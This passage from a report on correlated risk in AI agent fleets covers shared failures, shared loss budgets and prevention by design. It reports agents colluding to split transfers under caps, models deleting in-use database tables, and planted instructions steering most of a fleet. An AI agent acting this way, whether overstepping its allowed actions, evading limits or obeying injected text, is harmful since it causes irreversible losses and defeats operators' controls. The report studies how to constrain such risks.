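| Chance of losing over $80 million | practically none | 0.1% | 0% to 0.5% |

The Gaussian copula understates the chance of a $40 million loss by more than half but overstates the chance of an $80 million one, because a shock here leaves about half the agents working. Chen's all-wrong rate would be almost useless for this fleet, because all hundred agents practically never fail together, yet the fleet still exceeds any reasonable risk budget.

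Pairwise data are still worth having. The agents' separate records allowed an ES of up to $80 million, and the joint failure rate of pairs lowers that ceiling to $55 million without any assumption about the copula. If *N* agents fail in a month, then *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs fail, and the average of that number is 9,900 times the pair rate of 0.30%, or 29.7. Let *a* be the average number of failures in the fleet's worst 1% of months. Since the average of a square is at least the square of the average,

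$$a(a-1)\le\frac{29.7}{0.01}=2{,}970,\qquad a\le 55.$$

Only the average rate over all pairs enters this calculation, so the agents need not be alike.

### Two copies of one model

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) used retail and finance missions, which are much closer to an agent's work than mathematics problems are. The missions included applying a refund policy, enforcing a transaction limit and checking a name against a watchlist. One agent did its part and handed the work to a second. Fixed code, rather than an AI model, judged whether each agent had broken a rule. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran 18,000 missions, 6,000 for each of three choices of second agent. The first agent always ran on Mistral's mistral-small-24b.

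| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, where either does | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90% | 784 |
| A smaller model from the same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 74% | 131 |
| A model from another vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. If the agents' failures are independent, the odds ratio is one.

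With two copies of one model, at least one agent failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 of those. Both agents failed in 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if agents with the same failure rates failed independently. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between their failures. Choosing that model from a different vendor did not reliably reduce it further, contrary to the paper's prediction.

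The raw share of joint failures is higher for the other vendor's model (79%) than for the same vendor's (74%), but this is an artifact. The smaller model from the same vendor was weaker and failed alone in 757 missions, which lowered its share. The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences in failure rates, though the decision to emphasize it was made only after the data had been seen.

In a handoff, bad work by the first agent can cause the second to fail even if they share no weakness. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore tested two more designs in which the agents never saw each other's output. Copies of one model again failed together far more often than different models did. In one of these designs, two identical agents stayed the same while a third agent's model was changed. None of 15 comparisons showed a change in how that pair failed together, so drift between the test runs probably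 does not explain the main result.

Still, an odds ratio of 107 between models from different vendors suggests that much of the association comes from the missions, some of which were probably too hard for any model of this size. The study also included only one alternative from each vendor, and each replacement differed from the original in ability as well as vendor. The data therefore don't show that a second vendor is useless in general.

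### When more data makes the estimate worse

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if an operator fits a copula to such data and reports a cautious confidence bound, the bound can become more misleading as data accumulate. Suppose three agents each succeed with probability 0.6, and any two both succeed with probability 0.465. A Gaussian copula that matches these figures implies that all three succeed with probability 0.392, but another joint distribution with the same figures for single agents and pairs gives only 0.330.

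If the second distribution is the true one, the fitted model is wrong by Δ = 0.062, and no amount of data on single agents and pairs will reveal it. The operator subtracts a safety margin *G<sub>n</sub>* for sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* missions. The reported bound is safe only if the margin covers the model's error:

$$P(\text{bound is safe})=P(G_n\ge\Delta)\longrightarrow 0.$$

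In simulations, a bound meant to be safe 95% of the time was safe 36% of the time after 250 missions, 7% after 500 and 1% after 2,000. With few data, the margin happened to be wide enough to cover the model's error. When the Gaussian copula was the true model, the same method was safe 94% to 96% of the time at every sample size. The theorem therefore applies only when the fitted model errs on the optimistic side, and the operator cannot tell from the data whether it does.

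### A floor without a dependence model

As an alternative, the authors search through all the joint distributions that the data allow and report the worst. With *m* agents there are 2<sup>*m*</sup> combinations of success and failure, and a joint distribution *Q* gives each one a probability. For every measured group *S* of agents, the data supply a confidence interval from *l<sub>S</sub>* to *u<sub>S</sub>* for the chance that the whole group succeeds. The certified floor is

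$$\min_Q\;Q(\text{all succeed})\quad\text{subject to}\quad l_S\le Q(\text{all in }S\text{ succeed})\le u_S\ \text{ for every measured }S.$$

The objective and the constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The intervals are wide enough that all of them hold at once with probability at least 95%. When they do, the true distribution is among the candidates, so the minimum cannot exceed the true success rate.

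A test of this method used four agents running on one model and covered 717 missions. All four agents succeeded in 53.3% of them. Measurements of single agents and pairs gave a certified lower bound of 24.55% on that rate, and adding the four groups of three raised the bound to 41.16%. Most of the remaining gap between the bound and the observed rate comes from sampling error. If the measured rates were exact, the data on groups of up to three would place the true rate between 52.7% and 53.4%.

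An operator who has run all four agents together can do better by counting the missions in which all succeeded, which gives a floor of about 50%. The linear program is useful when the agents have run together only in smaller groups. It assumes that missions are independent draws from an unchanging source, so a model upgrade invalidates the certificate. The number of combinations also doubles with each agent, so the program cannot be used in this form for a fleet of a hundred. The $55 million ceiling above comes from applying the same idea to the number of failures, which has only 101 possible values.

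### No joint failures in *n* trials

All of these methods need joint failures to count, and the most dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that *n* independent trials contain none. If the true rate is *r*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% once *r* exceeds about 3/*n*. So a clean record shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For the 130 multiple-choice questions on which Chen's models were never all wrong, that is 2.3%. (Chen's own limit of 3% comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.)

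A shock reaches all the agents in a fleet at once, so each month counts as one trial, however many agents are running. Three years without a shock are therefore still consistent with a shock rate as high as about 8% a month.

If each shock costs about $50 million, a $10 million budget in 99% ES allows shocks in at most about 0.2% of months. Confirming a rate that low takes 1,500 months, or 125 years, without a shock. When shocks do occur, the relative error of the estimated rate is roughly one over the square root of their number, so an estimate accurate to 10% needs about a hundred shocks. At a rate of 1.2% a month, observing that many would take almost 700 years.

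Testing can shorten part of this measurement. An operator can send the same false price alert to every agent in a sandbox and count how many act on it. A few dozen such trials would show whether the shock causes a tenth of the fleet to fail or all of it. The operator would still have to estimate how often false alerts arrive in real life, using the data feed's history or judgment.

### Wrong answers and harmful actions

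Both experiments measure the first half, how models behave when they all receive the same task. They are good evidence that errors cluster and that two copies of one model are a poor check on each other. Estimating a loss distribution from these results takes several more steps.

One obstacle to applying these results to the hundred-agent example is that the models failed on roughly 15% to 50% of tasks, compared with 0.8% a month in the example. The Gaussian and t copulas differ in whether clustering persists as failures become rarer. Bhardwaj and colleagues have a little evidence on this. When they used the stronger model Grok 4.5 as the first agent, it failed in only 1.7% of missions and the second agent failed in 5.9%. Both failed in 29% of the missions where either did, far below the earlier 79%, but the second agent failed in all 33 missions in which Grok did. That is a strong association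 at low failure rates, although in a handoff the first agent's mistake may have caused the second's.

The tests also count every wrong answer the same, although Chen's 67 models could all be wrong in different ways. This matters for a fleet because if some purchasing agents order too much and others too little, part of the error cancels, whereas identical mistakes add up. The rates also don't carry over to attacks, since an attacker will look for an input that defeats every agent, however rarely such inputs appear in a benchmark.

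Finally, agents can do harm together without making any mistake that a test would catch. Each of Mohammadi's fifty purchasing agents was right to buy when the price alert arrived, so a benchmark of purchasing decisions would have given them all perfect scores.

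## Charging every action to one shared account

A shared account lets an operator limit the total risk from fifty purchasing agents without estimating how often they will buy at once. The operator may never see enough price alerts to make that estimate. A trusted program between the agents and the outside world charges each action to a common balance before it takes effect, and rejects any action that would overdraw the balance. Because the program counts orders as they arrive, the limit applies whatever caused them.

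Mohammadi calls this balance an irreversibility budget. An earlier proposal for military AI agents, *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), uses the same name for a simpler scheme. That scheme scores each action's irreversibility from zero to one, adds up the scores, and requires a human to renew the agent's authority once the total reaches a limit the commander has set. Mohammadi's version charges for losses instead of scores and covers many agents at once.

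### The charge for one action

A firm can cancel a draft order for nothing, but it may lose the whole value of a signed long-term contract. Mohammadi therefore bases the charge on residual loss, which is what remains after the firm has recovered all it can. Nobody knows this amount when an agent places an order, so the charge is a quantile of it, which is another name for its VaR. At the 95% level used in the simulation, the charge for an action *e* with residual loss *L<sub>e</sub>* is

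$$c(e)=\mathrm{VaR}_{95\%}(L_e).$$

In the simulation, the firm recovers 75% of an order's price on average, and in 95% of cases it loses no more than 52% of the price. On a $50,000 order, it therefore loses $12,500 on average, and the account is charged the 52% figure, $26,000. A $250,000 account has room for nine such orders.

The program reads the charge for each action from an audited specification of the tool, not from the agent. It identifies the type of action from evidence such as the tool's identity and the form of the request. A compromised agent can still propose a nonrefundable transfer, but it can't get a lower charge by labeling the transfer refundable. If the program cannot identify an action, it applies the highest charge among the types that might fit.

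### Reserve, confirm, cancel

Every charge goes to three accounts: the agent's own, that of the workflow it belongs to, and that of the firm that owns them both. Before an order goes out, the program checks that

$$\text{reserved}+\text{committed}+c(e)\le B$$

in all three, where *B* is the budget of the account in question. If one of them lacks room, the program rejects the order. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three. It confirms the charge when the order goes through, and cancels it if the order falls through or the firm manages to undo it.

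The program must check the budget and reserve the charge in a single step. Suppose $30,000 remains and two agents each propose an order with a charge of $26,000. If the program checked first and recorded later, both orders could pass before it recorded either. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proves that a single indivisible step prevents this for any number of agents and any timing. The total of reserved and committed charges starts within the budget, each new reservation keeps it there, and a confirmation only moves an amount from reserved to committed. Each operation also carries an identifying key, so an agent that retries after a timeout doesn't buy twice.

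The proof assumes that the program can always reach the account and determine each action's outcome. Wei and Xiong would have the program reject every action when the account is unreachable, and treat the budget for an action with an unknown outcome as used. They also point out that someone can easily get around the limit by splitting a goal into *n* tasks, each with a fresh budget of *B*, and so use a total of *nB* unless a higher account covers all the tasks.

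The bookkeeping is fast in the memory of one machine, where Mohammadi measured 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge at all three levels. A real account would also have to save every charge and coordinate between machines.

### Three hundred simulated trading days

Each of Mohammadi's 300 runs covers 1,000 time steps. The fifty agents together normally propose about 25 purchases per run, and they propose about 125 more during a 50-step price alert. A typical order is around $15,000, and every order respects the agent's $50,000 cap and rate limit. A run counts as an overrun if the residual loss exceeds the firm's $250,000 tolerance without anyone's approval.

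| Control | Average loss, as a multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Separate caps and rate limits | 2.4 |
| Circuit breaker that detects losses 50 steps late | 2.2 |
| Circuit breaker that detects losses at once | 1.03 |
| Shared account | 0.48 |

All 300 runs overran the budget with separate caps, but none did with the shared account. The probability of an overrun with the shared account is therefore below 1.3%, with 95% confidence.

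The circuit breaker halts the whole fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance. A 50-step delay lasts as long as the alert itself, so the breaker trips after most of the buying is over. The breaker nearly works without a delay, but a firm seldom learns immediately how much of an order it can recover.

The figure of 0.48 follows from the charge and the average loss. At a charge of 52%, a full account of $250,000 covers about $481,000 of orders. The firm loses a quarter of that on average, or about $120,000, which is 0.48 of the account. The safety margin comes from charging about twice the average loss.

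Mohammadi also varied the size of the fleet while keeping the tolerance at $250,000. With separate caps, ten agents stayed within the tolerance, two hundred reached 9.7 times it, and a thousand reached 48 times. These multiples are almost exactly proportional to the number of agents, so the 48 mainly reflects the decision to give a thousand agents the same tolerance as fifty. The more useful result is that the shared account stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance at every size. An operator using separate ES limits would have to recalculate them when adding agents, but one using the shared account would not.

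The shared account also limited agents that colluded to split a $1.5 million transfer into orders below the cap. It allowed $459,000 of the transfer, however finely the agents divided it, whereas separate caps allowed the full amount.

### What the account refuses

The drawback of this protection is refused work. With a budget equal to the tolerance, the account admitted all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders during it, although buying early was sensible for each agent. Once orders during the alert had used up the budget, the account refused routine orders too, until the next period began. A budget of half the tolerance still admitted 93% of routine orders. A budget of twice the tolerance admitted more of the orders during the alert, but 33% of runs then overran.

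Sharing an account also lets one group use up budget that others need. When one workflow went rogue, the others completed only 48% of their work. A sub-account limited to 60% of the budget raised this to 89%. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget cut transfers by colluding agents from $459,000 to $200,000. A patient attacker, however, got 72% of a campaign through by spreading it over three budget periods.

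Human approval can restore some of the refused work. With up to 50 approved exceptions per period, 93% of the work after an alert went ahead, and exposure rose by another $75,000. Mohammadi records this added exposure separately, as risk that someone chose to take, so it doesn't count as an overrun.

A running total is also a crude way to choose which actions to check, because it penalizes whatever comes last. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents on tasks of twenty actions each, with a controller that chose which actions to verify, test in a sandbox or send to a human. Seriously harmful actions occurred in 7.02% of tasks. Adding a risk budget for each task, while keeping the computing used for checks the same, raised the figure to 11.82%. Once the budget was used up, the controller checked low-risk actions late in the task, which left less computing for checking dangerous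 ones. This budget covered one task and prompted checks instead of refusals, so the result isn't direct evidence against an account shared by a fleet. It does suggest that an operator with few human reviewers should send them the riskiest actions, rather than those that come after the budget is used up.

### When the charges are wrong

All of the shared account's good results depend on correct charges. Mohammadi tested several ways in which they could be wrong.

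| Error | Runs that overran |
|---|---|
| Every charge is half its true value | 32% |
| Recovery falls from 75% to 25% during the alert | 59% |
| Recovery falls, and charges rise to match five steps later | 39% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers count as refundable | 77% |

Halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget, which is why the 32% is close to the 33% reported for the larger budget. The operator gets no warning, because the account's balance stays within its limit. Charges that are too high are easier to notice. When charges were four times their true value, the fleet completed only 5% of the work it proposed. Mohammadi therefore recommends erring on the high side.

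The fall in recovery is the most instructive failure, because the event that makes everyone buy could also make everyone try to cancel. An order charged at 52% of its price would then lose 75% on average. The total loss depends largely on how much of the budget is left when the alert arrives. If the account is unused, it admits $481,000 of orders, which lose about $361,000. If routine orders have already used half the budget, the total loss averages about $240,000, just inside the tolerance.

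Raising the charges during the alert helps only if it happens almost immediately. The burst adds roughly $20,000 of charges per step, enough to fill an unused account in about a dozen steps or a half-used account in about six. In the simulation, raising the charges ten steps late was no better than never raising them.

The 77% figure requires a mistake in the trusted part of the system, since agents can't label their own actions. When final transfers were recorded as refundable, the colluding agents moved $1.0 million.

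### Do real agents act together?

The simulation assumes that one trigger causes many agents to act. To test this, Mohammadi analyzed 38,452 public records of agents at work on two benchmarks: τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in material that agents read. Actions with outside effects, such as payments, deletions and messages, made up 22% of tool calls and tended to come near the end of a task.

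In τ-bench, Mohammadi treated repeated attempts at the same task as a fleet facing the same situation, and compared their agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The task largely determined which outside action an agent took. In AgentDojo, each fleet consisted of agents with different tasks that met the same planted instruction. The instruction led an average of 84% of a fleet to take the same outside action, and at least 48% in every fleet.

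The AgentDojo result is the stronger evidence, because those agents had no other reason to act alike. In τ-bench, agents agree partly because every agent that handles a valid refund request correctly will issue a refund. The records support the assumption that shared inputs produce shared actions, but they can't show how far recovery would fall when this happens, because neither benchmark measures losses or contains a fleet that shares a market or a budget.

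### Bounding charges and bounding losses

The account guarantees that the charges add up to no more than *B*. The operator wants the same limit on total losses, but with quantile charges, losses can still exceed it. Mohammadi says so explicitly and calls conservative pricing that allows for dependence the central open problem.

In the hundred-agent example, if each agent's month of work counts as one action, that action has a 99% VaR of zero, so its charge is also zero. The account would admit all hundred agents, or ten thousand, without using any of the budget, even though the hundred agents' 99% ES with the common shock is $51.5 million.

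Changing the confidence level does not solve the problem in general. *VaR at Its Extremes* (Mohammed, 2025) considers losses with a minimum of zero. The sum of their quantiles covers the corresponding quantile of the total at every confidence level only if the losses are comonotone. The sum may still be enough at one particular level, as it was in the simulation under ordinary conditions, but the operator has to know something about dependence to be sure. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (2014) notes that practitioners often find this confusing, because the sum equals the quantile of the total when losses are most strongly linked and can fall short of it when the link is weaker.

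Other charges do give a bound. The table applies them to the hundred agents, with a budget of $10 million.

| Charge for each action | What a full account bounds | Charge per agent | Agents admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% quantile | Nothing by itself | $0 | Any number |
| Average loss | The average total loss | $8,000 | 1,250 |
| 99% ES, fixed in advance | The ES of the total loss | $0.8 million | 12 |
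| Maximum loss | The total loss itself | $1 million | 10 |

Charging the maximum gives the strongest guarantee and has the simplest proof. If no action can lose more than its charge, then

$$\sum_e L_e\le\sum_e c(e)\le B$$

in every case, however the losses depend on each other. For purchases, the maximum is normally the full price, so the $250,000 account would admit five $50,000 orders instead of nine. On a mixture of refundable and final actions, Mohammadi's account completed 1.8 times the value of work that a cap on face value allowed. Certainty would therefore cost about 44% of the work, though the advantage of pricing by type fell to 1.2 times when the types of action were more alike. These comparisons assume correct charges. Given how often the account overran when they were wrong, an operator who cannot tolerate an overrun may prefer the cap. And some actions, such as disclosing a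 customer file, have no obvious maximum to charge.

Charging each action its average loss keeps average total harm within the budget, however the losses depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds even when earlier results affect later actions, provided each charge is at least the expected harm given everything known at that point. In their simulation, 54% of the actions that went ahead without checks failed this condition, because an estimate that is right on average is often too low. Average harm from those actions exceeded the smaller of two budgets by 10% and the larger by 2%.

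Because ES is subadditive, the sum of the actions' ES charges is never less than the ES of their combined loss, but an account that updates its charges as news arrives loses part of this protection. Suppose that two kinds of news are equally likely. After the first, an action loses $50,000. After the second, it loses $1 million with probability 0.05% and otherwise nothing. Its 99% ES is $50,000 after either kind of news, so it always fits within a $50,000 budget. Before the news, the worst 1% of cases consists of a 0.025% chance of losing $1 million and a 0.975% chance of losing $50,000. The average loss over those cases, which is the action's ES before the news, is $73,750 and exceeds the budget.

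### The Actuarial Action Interface

Hao-Hsuan Chen (not the Josef Chen who tested 67 models) designed an account that avoids this inconsistency and aims to bound losses as well as charges. It treats every action as something to insure. The Actuarial Action Interface compares each action with a safe default, a less powerful action that serves the same intention. The default for deleting a database table is to log the proposed deletion, and the default for a large refund is a draft that awaits human approval. With ρ for the risk measure, the charge is

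$$c(a)=\rho(\text{loss after } a)-\rho(\text{loss after the safe default}),$$

or zero if the difference is negative. Chen's *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires the contract to fix the default in advance, so that an operator can't choose one that makes the charge look small. The measure works backward from the final outcome, one step at a time. As a result, if one plan will look at least as risky as another tomorrow whatever happens, it also looks at least as risky today.

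The interface first quotes a charge, then reserves it and issues a token that permits only that action. When the agent's request reaches the database or payment system, the token works only if conditions still match the quote. If the budget is too small to cover the charge, the interface carries out the safe default or passes the request to a human. Unlike Mohammadi's account, the interface does not return any of the charge when an action turns out to be harmless.

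To bound actual losses, Chen divides a permitted probability of error, α, among the actions. If each charge fails to cover its action's extra loss with probability at most α<sub>*s*</sub>, and these probabilities sum to at most α, total extra losses stay within total charges with probability at least 1 − α. This is the union bound again, and it requires much higher charges. With α set to 5%, each of 150 simulated purchases would need a charge that covers 99.97% of cases, or about 80% of its price instead of 52%. Each of the hundred agents would need a charge equal to its 99.95% quantile, which is its maximum loss of $1 million.

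The guarantee also depends on charges covering losses as often as they should. The *Foundations* paper warns that standard statistical methods for setting charges may fail when an agent's behavior responds to the charges. Chen had not yet tested this coverage on separate data.

### Results in four settings

Chen measured how large a reserve the interface needs before it releases a given share of the authority agents request. More consequential actions count more toward that share, and the reserve is in the interface's own units.

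| Setting | Data | Half released | Three quarters | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| Retail service | 30 public records | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Airline service | 30 public records | 1,014 | 2,150 | not reached |
| Database changes | 360 replayed tasks | 6,457 | not reached | not reached |

The reserve needed to release half the authority is 22 times larger for databases than for refunds. (Another passage puts the database figure above 8,000, but the 55% release reported at that budget fits the lower number.) Chen attributes the order to irreversibility, since a dropped table is harder to undo than a refund. Because the paper covers so few settings and uses a synthetic loss model for refunds, its figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for setting a budget.

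In the database tasks, a small increase in the budget caused a large increase in losses. No agent deleted a table at any budget up to 6,250, and the average loss was at most $227. At 6,500, agents carried out destructive actions in 53% of the tasks, and the average loss rose to $947, compared with about $1,075 without any control.

A live test with three AI models gave similar results. At a budget of 500, the interface prevented all the loss in 30 out of 30 runs. This was nearly certain in advance for the table-deletion task, because the deletion alone was charged about 6,360. When the budget was 6,500, two OpenAI models in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in two of five, deleted a table that was still in use. The interface checks whether an action fits the budget, so an operator who sets a budget large enough for one catastrophic action has in effect approved it.

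### One boundary at a time

Chen also tested ways to evade the charges. A $500 refund carried a charge of 675, too much for a budget of 500. But ten $50 coupons each counted as a small, preapproved payment, so they passed without any charge. Chen's solution is to add up the payments *E* to one customer over a period and base the charge on the running total:

$$\Phi(E)=1.5\times\max(E-50,\,0).$$

Each coupon's charge is the increase in Φ it causes. These charges add up to Φ(500) − Φ(0) = 675, the same as for the single refund. Seven coupons would fit within the budget but the eighth would not, so the interface calculates the charge for the whole bundle before releasing any of them.

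This works only inside what Chen calls an underwriting boundary, the group of actions whose exposure the contract adds together. A boundary might cover one legal entity, one time window, one category of action and one currency. Agents inside it can share a reserve, but each boundary in the four experiments was a single task or scenario, so no experiment tested a fleet. If each of the fifty purchasing agents had its own boundary, the firm would have fifty separate budgets and be as exposed to a price alert as before.

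The *Foundations* paper says that contracts must link related companies, separate sessions and agents that act for one another, but leaves the design of the rules for doing so to later work. An account for agents from unrelated firms would also need a holder that all the firms accept.

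## Removing the shared cause instead of budgeting for it

A shared account limits the harm a common trigger can cause but leaves the trigger in place. Nagaraj and Lee argue that operators should remove the trigger. They accept that pooling, monitoring and repair work well on each agent's separate risk. But when harm is both shared and irreversible, they think an operator can reduce it only by design, before the agents start work. The operator can either take away the agents' ability to do the damage or break the link that exposes them all to one cause.

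The ESRB (2025), which monitors systemic risk in the European Union, also names widespread use of similar AI models as a source of correlated exposures, and a small number of providers as possible single points of failure. Nagaraj and Lee try to prove the consequences. They call all their parameters illustrative because they estimated none of them from real agents.

### Why a larger fleet does not dilute a shock

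Suppose that agent *k* loses

$$L_k = M B + \xi_k.$$

*B* is one in a month with a shock, which has probability *p*, and zero otherwise. *M* is what the shock costs each agent. The agent's individual loss, ξ<sub>*k*</sub>, has mean μ and is independent of the shock and of the other agents' individual losses. The average loss in a fleet of *K* agents is then

$$\bar L_K = M B + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\xi_k.$$

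As the fleet grows, the last term approaches μ by the law of large numbers. The shock term doesn't contain *K*, so it doesn't change. In a very large fleet, the average loss per agent is therefore μ in an ordinary month and *M* + μ in a month with a shock.

Now take ES at level τ, and suppose that *p* is at most 1 − τ. The worst 1 − τ of months then include every month with a shock, and those months make up a fraction *p*/(1 − τ) of the total. Averaging over the worst months gives

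$$\mathrm{ES}_\tau(\bar L_K)\longrightarrow \frac{M p}{1-\tau}+\mu.$$

We can take the limit inside ES because the ES values of two losses differ by at most the expected absolute difference between the losses divided by 1 − τ, and here that expected difference shrinks to zero.

This limit is the floor. The expected loss per agent is only *Mp* + μ, which equals the floor only if there is no shock. Vasicek's loan model uses the same reasoning.

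For a fleet like the hundred agents, *M* is $0.5 million, because a shock makes half of them lose $1 million each. Let μ be $2,000. At the 99% level, the formula applies only if shocks occur in at most 1% of months, so suppose they occur in 0.8% of months instead of 1.2%. The floor is then 0.8 × $0.5 million + $2,000, or $402,000 per agent, and the expected loss is $6,000 per agent.

The next table gives the 99% ES per agent at different fleet sizes. Each agent's individual loss is a 0.2% monthly chance of losing $1 million.

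| Fleet size | With the shock | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| 100 agents | $407,000 | $21,000 |
| Limit for a very large fleet | $402,000 | $2,000 |

Pooling removes $198,000 per agent in both columns. With the shock, the other $402,000 per agent remains however many agents are pooled, and the amount per agent is already close to that level with a hundred agents.

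Nagaraj and Lee checked the formula by simulating up to 2,048 agents, with a shock probability of 3% and ES at 95%. The simulated floor was 0.752 in their units, and the formula gives 0.750. This confirms the algebra but not the size or frequency of shocks to real fleets. They also extend the model to agents that influence or infect one another, which can raise the floor.

### One simulated agent and 256 of them

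A second set of simulations covers 500,000 twelve-step sessions of a customer-service agent that can move money. In 3% of sessions, an attack simultaneously raises the chance of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the recoverable share of the damage from 85% to 25%, and multiplies the reach of each harmful action by 2.5.

Multiplying the average probability, severity and reach gives an expected loss of $838 per session. The true figure is $1,775, because the three rise together. Attacks occur in only 3% of sessions but account for 98% of the worst 1%.

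Nagaraj and Lee then calculated the safety margin each agent would need to cover the recoverable part of these losses at the 99% level. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs $153, and this figure approaches the expected loss of $59 as the fleet grows. If all 256 agents run on one model, the margin falls only to $782 each.

The paper overstates its result when it describes the fleet on one model as getting practically no benefit from diversification. That fleet's margin per agent is five times the independent fleet's but 65% below a single agent's margin of $2,245. If the agents had been comonotone, the margin per agent would have stayed at $2,245.

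The simulation is also evidence for measuring risk by ES rather than VaR. With no controls, the agent's 99% VaR is about $17,000 and its 99% ES about $166,000. As the operator adds review and ways to reverse mistakes, VaR eventually drops below the permitted $2,500, so an operator who budgeted in VaR would approve the agent. ES never drops below that limit, because the tail contains irreversible transfers with a median size of $80,000, which these controls make rarer but not smaller.

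A limit on each session also fails to detect correlation between attacks. When Nagaraj and Lee raised that correlation from 0.55 to 0.80, the agent still met every limit. It had to, because the chance of an attack in any given session was still 3%. When they instead raised the chance of harm at each step by half, the agent broke almost every limit.

A small risk per session can also add up to many events across a fleet. With the most review the simulation allows, about 6.6 sessions in 10,000 still end in an irreversible transfer. That rate meets a limit of one in 1,000, but a fleet that handles a million sessions a year would cause about 660 such transfers in that time.

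Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the operator must make the transfers impossible. The figure also supports a global budget, because an operator who tolerated one event a year could divide that allowance by a million sessions and see that the limit was a thousand times too loose.

### The formula for irreversible harm

For a single agent, the argument begins with an assumption that neither review nor repair can reduce irreversible losses. Let θ be the smallest size of such a loss and *p*\* its probability per session under the worst attack considered. The agent's ES is then at least

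$$\theta\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{p^*}{1-\tau}\right),$$

however much the operator spends on those two controls. With θ = $50,000, a probability of about 0.59% and τ = 99%, the bound is $29,708. The permitted ES is $2,500, so the operator can reject the design before testing any controls. The simulated minimum is higher still, at $147,979, because most irreversible losses are well above $50,000.

The version for a fleet adds the shared shock. A fraction *g* of the agents is exposed to it. In a shock, each exposed agent causes an irreversible loss of θ with probability φ. All other agents, and the exposed ones in ordinary months, do so with a lower probability φ<sub>0</sub>. Prevention of strength *c* removes that fraction of the extra risk, so *c* = 1 removes all of it. In a very large fleet, the ES per agent tends to

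$$F=\theta\varphi_0+\theta\,g\,(\varphi-\varphi_0)(1-c)\,\frac{p}{1-\tau}.$$

Neither the number of agents nor the amount of monitoring appears in the formula. For a given shock and severity, the operator can only raise *c* or lower *g*. The two enter as the product *g*(1 − *c*), so exposing half as many agents has the same effect as preventing half of the extra risk.

With θ = $1 million, φ = 50%, φ<sub>0</sub> = 0.2% and shocks in 0.8% of months, the formula becomes $2,000 + *g*(1 − *c*) × $398,400. A $10 million budget for a hundred agents allows an ES of $100,000 each, so *g*(1 − *c*) has to be a little under a quarter. The operator could expose only about 23 agents to the shared cause, block about 77% of the extra risk in all hundred, or combine smaller steps of both kinds.

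Staged updates are an easy way to lower *g*. If an operator gives a new version of the model to a few agents first, a fault in that version reaches only those agents.

Moving agents to other models is less effective than the formula suggests, because the formula treats every agent outside the exposed group as safe from shocks. Suppose the operator splits the hundred agents evenly among four models, each with its own independent shock in 0.8% of months. The fleet's 99% ES falls from $40.7 million to $13.6 million, but it would be less than $11 million if only one group of 25 faced shocks. With four exposed groups, at least one has a shock in about 3.2% of months, four times as often as before. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since there is evidence that agents on different providers' models may still fail together.

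### What review can stop

The claim that monitoring cannot help comes from the assumption that it acts too late. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, stronger review leaves the fleet's irreversible losses unchanged because they built that result into the model.

In their own single-agent simulation, however, review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines, including irreversible transfers. They acknowledge that if review stops a share *q* of these transfers, the lower bound is multiplied by 1 − *q*. Applying the same factor to the simulated minimum of $147,979 gives about $14,800 at *q* = 90%, still about six times the permitted $2,500. Review would have to stop more than 98% of the transfers to meet that limit. Prevention therefore remains the likely answer in this example, but because review stops too few transfers, not because it can't help in principle.

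Another of their theorems concerns monitoring while agents run. If irreversible actions arrive at a constant rate Λ, the chance of at least one by time *T* is

$$1-e^{-\Lambda T}$$

under every monitoring policy. The proof assumes that each action completes instantly and that monitoring doesn't change the rate. Nothing the monitor learns can then arrive before the damage.

Some incidents come close to this. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the deletion took nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a similar allegation against the coding agent Claude Code. A person would struggle to intervene in either case, but 103 seconds is long enough for an automatic check to halt a deletion partway. The database owner could also have required a second approval, or kept deleted data for a week.

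Nagaraj and Lee would agree, because they count mandatory delays and confirmation steps as prevention. An action that takes a day to become final is no longer instantaneous, so the operator has a chance to stop it. They also count a hard limit on the total orders that trading agents can send. By that definition, Mohammadi's shared account is prevention too, since it rejects an order before it takes effect. The theorem rules out controls that respond to losses afterwards, such as the circuit breaker that detected them 50 steps late, but it doesn't rule out a budget that the operator enforces in advance.

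Their list of preventive limits for trading also includes a switch that stops agents from acting in unison. Danielsson (2025) warns in *AI and financial stability* that AI systems cannot simply be turned off once other systems depend on them, and that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. A switch that only rejects new orders above a limit would avoid part of this problem, since the agents could continue their other work.

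### How many agents the floor allows

Nagaraj and Lee say that no choice of fleet size can lower the floor on irreversible harm. This is true of the average loss per agent, which is what their formula measures. But a global risk budget applies to the total loss, which grows with every agent.

At $402,000 per agent, a $10 million budget allows about 24 agents. An exact calculation, which includes the small remaining benefit of pooling, also gives 24, because the fleet's ES is $9.9 million with 24 agents and $10.4 million with 25. Separate ES limits would have allowed only 16, because each agent's own ES is $600,000.

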